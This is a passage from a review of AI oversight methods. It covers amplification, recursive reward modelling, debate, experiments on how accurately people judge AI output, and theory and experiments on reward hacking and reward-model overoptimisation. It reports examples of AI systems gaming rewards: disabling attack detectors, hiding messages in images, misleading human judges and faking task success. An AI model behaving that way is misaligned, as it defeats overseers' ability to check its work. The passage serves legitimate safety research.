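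To improve reliability, Christiano proposes having three copies discuss a problem, each suggest an action, and vote on which suggestions they approve of. If each copy fails 1 per cent of the time, two fail together only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But voting is harder when a question has many acceptable answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies cannot agree on which are good, a vote may still produce the bad answer 1 per cent of the time. A faulty copy that is much cleverer than the others may also persuade them, and checking each other takes time away from the problem. Splitting tasks makes the group more capable but less reliable, and voting does the opposite. Christiano hopes that alternating the two will improve both capability and reliability, which he considers plausible but far from certain.

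For security, Christiano suggested splitting up the input as well as the work. Each person would see only a small question, such as whether a certain conclusion follows from two premises. A manipulative argument may lose much of its power if no single person reads it in full. He later added that this method cannot work on its own. Some judgements are also gut reactions that nobody can split further, so finer splitting will not repair a faulty one.

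Splitting can remove some systematic errors, though. Someone who thinks 91 looks prime will get it right if they ask separately whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides it. But a person who feels sure that 91 is prime has no reason to split the question. Amplification therefore relies on people to recognise which of their own judgements need checking.

### When the person scores the work

In the toy experiments, X imitated the amplified human's answers. Christiano and colleagues expect that in many important uses, the amplified human would instead score X's work, and X would be trained to raise the score. Leike and colleagues developed this version, which they call recursive reward modelling and describe as an instance of iterated amplification.

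Their method trains a series of agents. A person trains the first agent, A₁, by judging its work unaided. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. In one example, a person trains an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to score them would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Each assistant's job is easier than writing a novel, and the person can train the assistants in the same way.

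This demands a lot of whoever divides up the evaluation. Leike and colleagues write that the decomposition "needs to be exhaustive", because the new agent may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. Forgetting to ask about disruption from building work would leave a gap in a person's answer, but a system trained on scores for cost, usefulness and safety may choose a plan that digs up the whole city at once to save a little money. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to assess and another look for what is missing. This would help with aspects that somebody would recognise as important once they heard them, but not with those whose importance nobody sees.

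They also leave open whether errors grow from one agent to the next. Suppose, for example, that each generation adds 1 percentage point of new error and passes on a fixed share of the error it inherits. If it passes on half, the total error never exceeds 2 per cent. If it passes on all of it, the error rises by a point each time. Leike and colleagues hope that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, could keep the errors from growing. The good behaviour of each agent would then follow from that of the one before, as in a proof by induction. Without such a bound, the induction fails, and the person is less likely to notice because they play a smaller part in the evaluation at each generation.

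### Knowing what the agent knows

Scoring an agent's work raises another difficulty, called informed oversight. An overseer can be more intelligent than the agent and still not know something the agent knows about its own answer. *Informed oversight*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives two examples. In the first, an agent solves a sudoku puzzle and hands in part of its solution. An overseer who has found a different solution may be unable to tell whether that part belongs to any complete solution. In the second, an agent has to produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. The overseer cannot tell the clean pictures from the others, so it has to give them all the same score.

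The sudoku agent can settle the question by showing the rest of its solution, and the overseer can reward it for doing so. The cat pictures are harder to judge because revealing a hidden message proves that it is there, but no short proof shows that a picture has none. The overseer needs someone to reveal any hidden message, and the agent that made the picture has no reason to do so.

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Christiano why an overseer could not refuse to approve any action they don't understand, since later rounds of amplification could make up for holding the agent back. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who rejects them all will have a less useful system than a developer who takes the risk. By the time amplification has made those reasons clear, the agent will have found other actions whose reasons are even harder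 to discover.

Dai suggested that the agent could explain its actions, or that the overseer could approve an action because it visibly works. Christiano answered that an overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, which leads towards debate. He added that an agent may have learned patterns from its training data that no explanation would convey. An action can also appear to work when it doesn't. If an overseer rewards an agent whenever a computer network shows no sign of attack, the agent may learn to disable whatever detects attacks.

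Christiano also doubted that one could separate the actions people understand from the rest, because every action has some consequences the overseer understands and some they don't. He conceded that people often have to rely on what has worked before, and that this reintroduces the problem. Dai pointed out that it also affects people working alone. Someone who tries several ways to protect a network may find one that merely fools the detector, and then use it everywhere.

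Dai's rule protects against actions that puzzle the overseer, but not against actions that seem clear and have a flaw the overseer hasn't thought of. To apply the rule well, overseers would need to know the limits of their own understanding.

Amplification is supposed to help because the overseer can question many copies of the agent, and should therefore know more than any one of them. This works only if the overseer asks questions that bring out the relevant knowledge.

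### Ought's experiments with people

The research organisation Ought ran experiments with human participants and no machine learning to test whether people can do the work that amplification gives them. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* describes the aim as finding out when a group can do complex thinking if each member sees very little of the whole.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists an early project called Relay Programming, in which people took turns working on mathematical programming puzzles. In *Solving math problems by relay*, a participant recalls that one puzzle about primes clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Programming may be unusually easy to divide, and one person's memory of one puzzle is weak evidence.

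Ought (2020) later ran a more careful experiment on film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations from the review, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut it. The judges never saw the review. Each judged a single step, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim, or whether the claim would follow if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

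The analysis covers 49 of these cases and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, which confirms that they could not guess the answers. For each version of the experiment, Ought then chose the scoring rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of accepted claims true.

| What the judges could use | Claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | True claims rejected | Overall accuracy |
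|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 | 2 | 23 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 11 | 9 | 16 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, judged one step at a time | 11 | 10 | 14 | 69% |

Judging in pieces was better than nothing, but it still rejected more than half of the true claims. These are the most favourable figures, because Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the data. Under the best rule for the full version, almost any judge could get a claim rejected by giving one of its steps a low enough probability. When Ought took the middle judge's estimate and required it to exceed 75 per cent, accuracy fell to 55 per cent. Ought does not claim that adding subclaims made a real difference, and a gap of 4 percentage points on about 50 claims could easily be chance.

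The judges disagreed widely, which is a random error that more judges could reduce. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps their average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim. More judges would not remove that tendency, which is probably why relying on the most sceptical judge worked better.

Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one of its rules. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The judges saw quotations calling the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats" and took them literally, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Several remarks scattered through the review would have made this clear to anyone who read the whole page, but no short quotation was enough to show it.

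The experts who built the cases also made mistakes, which contributed substantially to eight of twelve failures on true claims under the same rule. Some experts wrote ambiguous claims, and others chose subclaims that were too specific or evidence that was too weak. They made these errors even though they had read the whole one-page review and only had to divide an argument into a few parts. Other claims failed because the evidence was hard to divide. In one review, a paragraph described a film's scenes in a way that made the reviewer's approval obvious, but no single sentence gave much evidence of the film's quality.

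The full version averaged 4.2 steps per claim. If the steps were independent, accepting 42 per cent of the true claims would mean that a good step passed about 81 per cent of the time. At that rate, a case with 20 steps would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. Ought expected larger trees to do better because each step would be simpler. That may be right, but each step would have to become much more reliable to offset the added steps.

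This experiment was small and exploratory, and Ought had not yet tried several improvements it proposed, such as letting the second expert explain a rebuttal in words. Still, it suggests that splitting a task can create errors, because people lose the context they would have used to correct those errors.

### Letting the debaters choose the questions

Christiano and colleagues treat debate and amplification as closely related because in both, AI systems help a person with subquestions, which can lead to further subquestions. Leike and colleagues make the link more exact. In recursive reward modelling, each agent that helps with the evaluation adds a turn, as each reply does in a debate, so the method has the same form as the alternating formula behind the debate theorem. With ideal people, the two methods should be able to answer mostly the same questions.

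Amplification requires the person to think of the subquestions, whereas debate only requires them to see that a subquestion matters once a debater has raised it. If the person never thinks to ask what a transit system will cost to maintain, amplification may leave out maintenance costs, but in a debate the opponent can win by bringing them up. A person using amplification could ask a copy of X, the model being trained, what they have missed, and Christiano and colleagues expect that a capable X might eventually suggest subquestions itself. But a copy that imitates helpful answers has less incentive to look hard for an omission than an opponent who will lose without finding one.

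Debate also gives the person fewer chances to make random errors. In the tree of 1,023 questions, a debate follows one path through ten levels. If the judge has a 1 per cent chance of error at each level, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent, whereas amplification without voting is almost certain to fail. This advantage can disappear when errors are systematic, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any question in the tree that misleads everyone, as Alice did with 91. If each question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misleading in this way, the tree has about a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one, so in the worst case debate fails as often as amplification does. The debater can also divide the problem in a way that hides the flaw from both the opponent and the judge.

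## How accurate are people when they judge AI output?

Debate and amplification both leave some judgements to people, so it matters how often people err and whether they err on the same questions. In the simplest experiments, people see an AI system's answer or chat with the system, then say which answer is right. Most of these tasks are larger than the single steps that a debate's judge would assess, so the error rates don't apply directly to debate, but the kinds of mistake probably do.

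### Deferring to the model

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and came to doubt that it had. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none.

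Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20 out of 100 questions, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time on every kind of question. Together they will get 76 right, six more than the model alone, although the person has not checked anything the model wrote. That advantage disappears once a better model also answers those 20 correctly.

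The transcripts don't prove this explanation, since people may also have longer conversations about harder questions. The explanation also doesn't cover the other half of the 2022 study, in which people answered questions about long stories that nobody had time to finish. People with the model did better there too, and the length of the conversation made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an artificial language).

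In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. They were right 55 per cent of the time before the chat and 71 per cent afterwards, according to the extended version of the paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025). The model got three of the four questions right when asked directly, so people would have scored 75 per cent by copying its answers.

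In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong. In 40 of these, the person had noticed the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by asking in different ways. In another 20, the model had settled on the right answer during the chat. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a skilled deceiver or a model whose false beliefs were consistent.

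In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They stated a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 36 of the 48. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group scored 73 per cent and the other group 74 per cent, so neither did better than the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying GPT-4.

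People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Many had treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists also thought that only 39 per cent of its suggestions would point a layperson towards the right answer.

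The judges probably shared much of this error, because they all read the same answer and it biased them in the same direction. People's confidence in the right answer also varied about three times as much between questions as between people. Adding more judges of this kind would mostly reproduce GPT-4's answers.

The experiments tested laypeople with simple kinds of help, and Recchia and colleagues say the results are weak evidence about stronger methods such as a full debate. But they cite other research that found similar problems. In a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The review found no overall difference in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

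### How much a vote recovers

A fact-checking study at Google DeepMind gives a better idea of how much error people share, because several people judged each item. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to research online whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and the majority verdict was right 80.6 per cent of the time.

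If the raters had made independent mistakes at the same rate on every sentence, a majority of five would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The actual vote removed only a little more than a third as much error as it would have in that case. The comparison is rough because the number of ratings varied and the study counted ties as "inaccurate". Some of the labels treated as correct may also be wrong, since they came from human raters, although more careful ones. Even so, many of the remaining errors were probably on sentences that misled most people.

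In a later round, people judged the 280 sentences on which DeepMind's automated fact-checker was least confident, using search results and quotations it had collected. Individual accuracy was again 75.1 per cent, but the majority was right on 84.5 per cent of the sentences, about four percentage points more than in the earlier round. The evidence may have helped people avoid making the same mistakes as each other, though the two rounds used different sentences and some of the later raters had more practice.

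### Judges who agree with one another more than with the truth

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is the best-known warning about human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a system against a reward model fitted to people's judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a system's work before and after the system was trained this way. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and gave ten students ten minutes to check each computer program.

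| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage; general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions about a passage; judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 percentage points |

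Training made the systems barely more accurate, but it made their work more convincing. They learned to pick or invent evidence for wrong answers. They also learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the judges' tests while failing other tests.

Judges in the programming study also tended to make similar mistakes. The correlation between two judges' verdicts was 0.63, while the correlation between a judge's verdict and the truth was only 0.49. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, two of them would have agreed only because both tracked the truth, and their verdicts would have had a correlation of 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. Even the average verdict of an unlimited number of such judges would have a correlation of only about 0.62 with the truth (0.49 divided by the square root of 0.63).

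A likely reason is that the judges all checked programs in much the same way. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and did not try difficult inputs such as very large numbers. Nearly all of the judges would have missed the fault in a program that failed only on such inputs.

In the reading task, the judges could see only part of the evidence. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. A judge with three minutes has to rely heavily on the parts that the answer quotes, and the system being judged chooses those parts. Different judges could easily make the same error as a result, because everyone who checks the answer starts from the same quotes.

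Later work has cast doubt on the claim that ordinary training made the judges worse. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the training code, including one that cut short about 35 per cent of the programming prompts. They argue that in the reading task the system learned to be persuasive because it could not learn to be right.

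Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task that used general user preferences. With a newer base model, more realistic settings and the bugs fixed, the result reversed, and training seemed to make the answers much more accurate. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. In a forum post about the critique, they stress that they accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

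Wen and colleagues' figures are still a fair measure of how badly people in a hurry judge persuasive wrong answers, but they are now weak evidence that standard training produces such answers.

### Close calls and hidden differences

Many reward models learn from comparisons in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, estimates the difference in quality from how often people prefer one answer to the other. If they split evenly, it treats the two answers as equally good.

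People may also split evenly because one answer has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. The theoretical preprint *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log odds that someone picks the first answer as η + βΔ. Here Δ is the real difference in quality, β is how much of that difference a person with limited attention notices, and η is any pull towards one answer regardless of quality, such as a preference for a familiar format.

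Suppose first that η is zero. A small difference that people notice fully (Δ = 0.2, β = 1) and a large one that they barely notice (Δ = 4, β = 0.05) both give log odds of 0.2, so about 55 per cent of people choose the better answer. A reward model would treat the two cases alike, even though a mistake in the second is far worse.

When η is zero, inattention produces only random error, but the number of labels needed to average it out grows as 1/(βΔ)². If people pick up a tenth as much of the difference, they need about a hundred times as many labels. But if the worse answer is also more attractively written, with η = −0.5, only about 43 per cent of people will choose the better one in the second case. More labels will not remove this error, because people share it.

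Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and 100 people compare each pair. A beats B by 52 to 48 and beats C by the same margin, because A's advantages are hard to see. B beats C by 62 to 38, because C's faults are obvious next to B. A wins 104 comparisons and B wins 110, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. Xing proves that this can happen and shows that no other way of fitting the same choices can reliably separate quality from attention.

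The evidence that this affects real data is modest. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. The best set of scores, one per model, left 4.2 per cent of the variation in the results unexplained, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. It could come from pooling votes by different people on different questions.

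Response times may help to distinguish close calls from hidden differences. In another dataset that Xing examined, 25 people judged which of two bars was nearer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The choices alone gave almost no information about the size of the difference. Judging angles is very different from judging an AI system's reasoning, but developers could easily record how long raters take.

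### What has helped

In the DeepMind study, showing people evidence without an opinion helped them most. This comparison again used the 280 sentences on which the automated fact-checker was least confident. When its verdict was right, seeing its search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When its verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 per cent with the evidence and 61.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

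Showing people the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well raised their accuracy to about 85 per cent when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Overall there was no clear gain. If an assistant gives every rater the same wrong verdict, raters who would otherwise have judged independently can all make the same mistake.

Practice seems to have helped more than voting. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. They had not randomly assigned people to practise, so some of the increase may have come from weaker raters dropping out. For these more experienced raters, seeing the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

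Dividing the work between people and AI also helped. The automated fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent of all the sentences. When Jain and colleagues used its verdict where it was confident and the human majority verdict elsewhere, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when those people had the evidence. This worked because the fact-checker's confidence predicted its accuracy well, and because people did fairly well on many of the sentences that were difficult for it.

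Recchia and colleagues' first experiment tested whether reading both sides would make people defer less to the model. Half of the participants read an argument for each answer, both written by the model, before chatting with it. They scored 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They moved less towards the model's answer, and an exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. But the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall, perhaps because trusting a model that is right three times out of four usually helps.

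Financial incentives had little visible effect. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference, but the bonus depended on whether an AI system could improve its own accuracy by copying their questioning strategy, and nobody earned it. In the second experiment, a later group could earn $15 for each correct answer. The freelancers who worked without the list of research questions scored 74 per cent with or without this bonus, although some of the instructions had also changed.

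These experiments also didn't find a good way to select judges. In the first, people with better numerical skills did somewhat better, but the correlation was only 0.25, so numerical skill accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in people's performance. In the second, self-reported legal or medical experience made no detectable difference. Neither experiment compared laypeople with specialists who could have answered the questions themselves, so the results don't show that expertise is useless.

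UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether other remedies would improve AI training: giving more weight to confident raters, letting raters discuss their judgements, or allowing them more time.

### Questions without an answer key

To measure how often judges are wrong, researchers need to know the right answers. They therefore choose questions that judges find hard but specialists can answer. Such answers are expensive to produce, especially when researchers also need to know where an argument goes wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts marked only 222 of the 319 medical items and 120 of the 192 Lojban items as reliable enough to use.

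*FindTheFlaws* also records what is wrong with each flawed solution, because judges can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. A judge who objects to a sound step and misses the faulty one still gets credit in an experiment that counts only the final verdict, but might not notice the next wrong answer.

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can still measure how often judges agree, but this doesn't show how often they are right. Suppose two judges agree on 82 per cent of yes-or-no questions. One of them must be wrong on each of the remaining questions, but they may also share mistakes on the questions where they agree. Each could be right 90 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, or each could be right only 60 per cent of the time, with both wrong together on 31 per cent of the questions.

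Checks for inconsistency have the same weakness. Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena looked for results that no single set of scores could explain, so it needed no answer key. But if everyone had consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, the votes would have passed that test.

UK AISI's agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could know in theory. This assumption defines a judge's error but doesn't provide a way to measure it. When no specialist can answer a question, developers have to extrapolate from questions that specialists can answer. Experts have already removed the ambiguous questions from that sample, so the measured error rate may be too low for the questions on which people most need help.

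## Why can a small error in the reward cause a large failure?

A judge's error rate, even if measured correctly, can be misleading once a system trains against that judge. The rate is an average over a sample of answers, usually ones written before this training. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, both those that are good and those that the judge overrates.

### One bad answer in a thousand

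Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 of a system's answers are good, and the judge scores them correctly. The remaining one is bad, but the judge scores it above every good answer. A user who takes one answer at random will get a bad one 0.1 per cent of the time. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and the user gets the one the judge scores highest. That answer will be bad whenever at least one of the n is bad, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

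| Answers the judge compares | Chance that the favourite is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

The judge is right about 99.9 per cent of answers in every row. But the more answers there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one of the judge's rare mistakes decides the result.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect to picking the highest-scoring answer from a batch, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. If each round of training doubles the odds of an overrated answer relative to a good one, overrated answers will grow from 0.1 per cent of the total to about 51 per cent after ten rounds and 99.9 per cent after twenty.

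The table assumes that the system writes its answers independently and that the judge overrates one in a thousand, however many the system writes. It also assumes that the judge's errors are large enough to put a bad answer above every good one, and that the judge would repeat them on a second look. Dropping either of the last two assumptions changes the result a great deal.

If the judge's scores were never off by more than 1 point out of 100, the judge's favourite could be at most 2 points worse than the best answer in the batch, however large the batch was. The gap reaches 2 points when the judge scores the best answer a point too low and the favourite a point too high.

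If the judge's errors varied independently each time, scoring each answer more than once would reduce them. Suppose the judge has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overrating a bad answer each time. If the judge scores every answer three times and uses the middle score, a bad answer benefits only if the judge overrates it at least twice, which happens about three times in a million. In a batch of 1,000 answers, the chance of this happening to any of them is at most 0.3 per cent. But if the judge repeats the same error every time, scoring three times doesn't help, and the chance that the judge's favourite is a bad answer stays at 63 per cent.

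Programmers face a version of this problem when they have a model write solutions until one passes a set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that more attempts do not stop a wrong program from passing, so accuracy has a ceiling that more computation cannot raise. For example, if 20 per cent of a model's attempts at a problem are correct and 5 per cent of the wrong ones also pass, about 83 per cent of passing programs will be correct, whether the first pass comes on the third attempt or the thirtieth. On two standard sets of programming problems, weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed than stronger models did. When the researchers counted the harm from accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

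### When a higher score means a worse result

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Several theorems describe when this happens.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a system that moves between states and observes a reward in each that may differ from the true reward. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which gives it the maximum observed reward. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the system gets than an ideal system that knows the true rewards.

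If any state could be corrupt in any way, no method can do well in the worst case. Every possible world has a mirror image in which the good states are bad and the corruption is reversed, and the system observes the same rewards in both. The robot therefore cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar reversal to show that behaviour doesn't reveal a person's preferences.

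Another theorem by Everitt and colleagues is closer to the case of an accurate judge. It assumes that at most two states are corrupt, that the system can move to any state, and that at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more out of 1. Even so, if 1,000 states might be corrupt, a system that maximises the observed reward can lose 0.999 per step. A system that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do equally badly, because nothing it observes shows which states are corrupt. Assuming that observed rewards are always close to true ones would avoid this result, but Everitt and colleagues note that all of their examples violate that assumption.

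They also suggest two ways to limit the damage. One is to let the system learn about a state from somewhere else, so that it doesn't rely on a corrupt state for information about that same state. This works well for faulty sensors, but a person with a mistaken belief may give the same wrong evaluation everywhere. The other is to choose at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the highest. In the earlier example, a user who picked at random from the judge's top 100 out of 1,000 answers would get a bad one about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a user who took the highest-scoring answer.

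Even when its sensors work, a reward can cause trouble by leaving out something that matters. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when raising a proxy (the score that stands in for the true reward) can never lower the true reward. They call the two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders.

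In their example, a robot has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, it scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can happen as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. A reversal becomes possible if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns an average of half a point of both true reward and proxy reward (the reward the owner actually gives). Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns one point of true reward but no proxy reward, so the proxy ranks it below the attic policy even though the owner would prefer it.

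Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this almost always happens. If the system can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is constant. If there are only finitely many policies, other unhackable proxies exist, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) excludes in a corrected version of the theorem.

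Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is very strict, because training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises it is worse than the one the developers started with.

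*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy would be much worse than acting at random. In the paper's model, random behaviour is fairly safe because causing a disaster takes skill. A coding agent at an electricity company would need considerable competence just to get a software change accepted. But a system that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed, imperfect score will cause a catastrophe unless its designers give it more information about what they want than is practical. A system with the right intermediate level of ability does well. The result depends on the assumption that maximising an arbitrary score nearly always ends terribly, which is plausible for an extremely powerful system but hard to test.

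### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a language model trains against an imperfect reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they replaced the human with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher, then optimised a language model against these smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

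The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers differ statistically from the original model's (the square root of the KL divergence). It grows slowly, from about 2.4 when n is 1,000 to 3.2 when n is 60,000. The constant α is how fast the gold score improves at first, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

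Not every kind of error would make the curve turn down. Suppose the smaller model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Choosing the highest scores will partly select for noise that raises the score, but the expected gold score will still rise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, half of the apparent improvement will be real. The example of one bad answer in a thousand is different because the error is rare but large enough to place the bad answer above every good one.

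Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. Using a larger language model did not make the gold score peak earlier, but they tested only two sizes.

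Some newer training methods fit the language model directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the 2022 experiment to newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they used up to 300,000 comparisons and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. They found that the largest possible gain in the gold score grows roughly as

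√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K, which corresponds to d², is how far the developers let the model move from its starting point. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has little to offer and may do harm. More data raises this limit very slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues also tested the effect of random labelling errors. About a third of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking, mostly for pairs of similar quality. The same trend still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. They suspect more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

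In both experiments the gold model is right by definition, so the only errors come from the smaller model imitating it imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that real people's labels also differ from what those people want. They give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A reward model that predicted human judgements perfectly would still have this problem.

Replacing human judges with language models doesn't remove the error. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that model judges reward plausibility rather than correctness when they score an answer without first committing to an answer of their own. Making them commit first prevented nearly all of the false acceptances.

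### Can training average the errors away?

Neural networks can learn surprisingly well from data that is mostly mislabelled, so one might expect biased human ratings to make a system only slightly worse.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. It still got 91 per cent right on a clean test. This works because 100 random labels include, on average, ten of each digit, so adding the one correct label gives the correct digit eleven and leaves each of the others with ten. The network also stayed accurate when the noise favoured particular wrong digits, as long as the correct one remained the most common. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that with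 ten classes and enough data, some networks can reach the best possible accuracy even if almost 90 per cent of the labels are wrong, provided every wrong label is equally likely.

These results don't carry over to systematic errors. In the digit experiments, a wrong label could depend on which digit the image showed, but not on anything else about the image. If people instead labelled every seven with a crossbar as a four, the most common label for those images would be wrong, and a good learner would learn to label crossed sevens as fours. More data would only make it more confident. A reward model learns people's systematic errors in the same way.

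The digit test also uses images chosen without regard to the network's errors. A system in training produces its own answers, and if it gets more reward for the ones the judge overrates, it will produce more of them.

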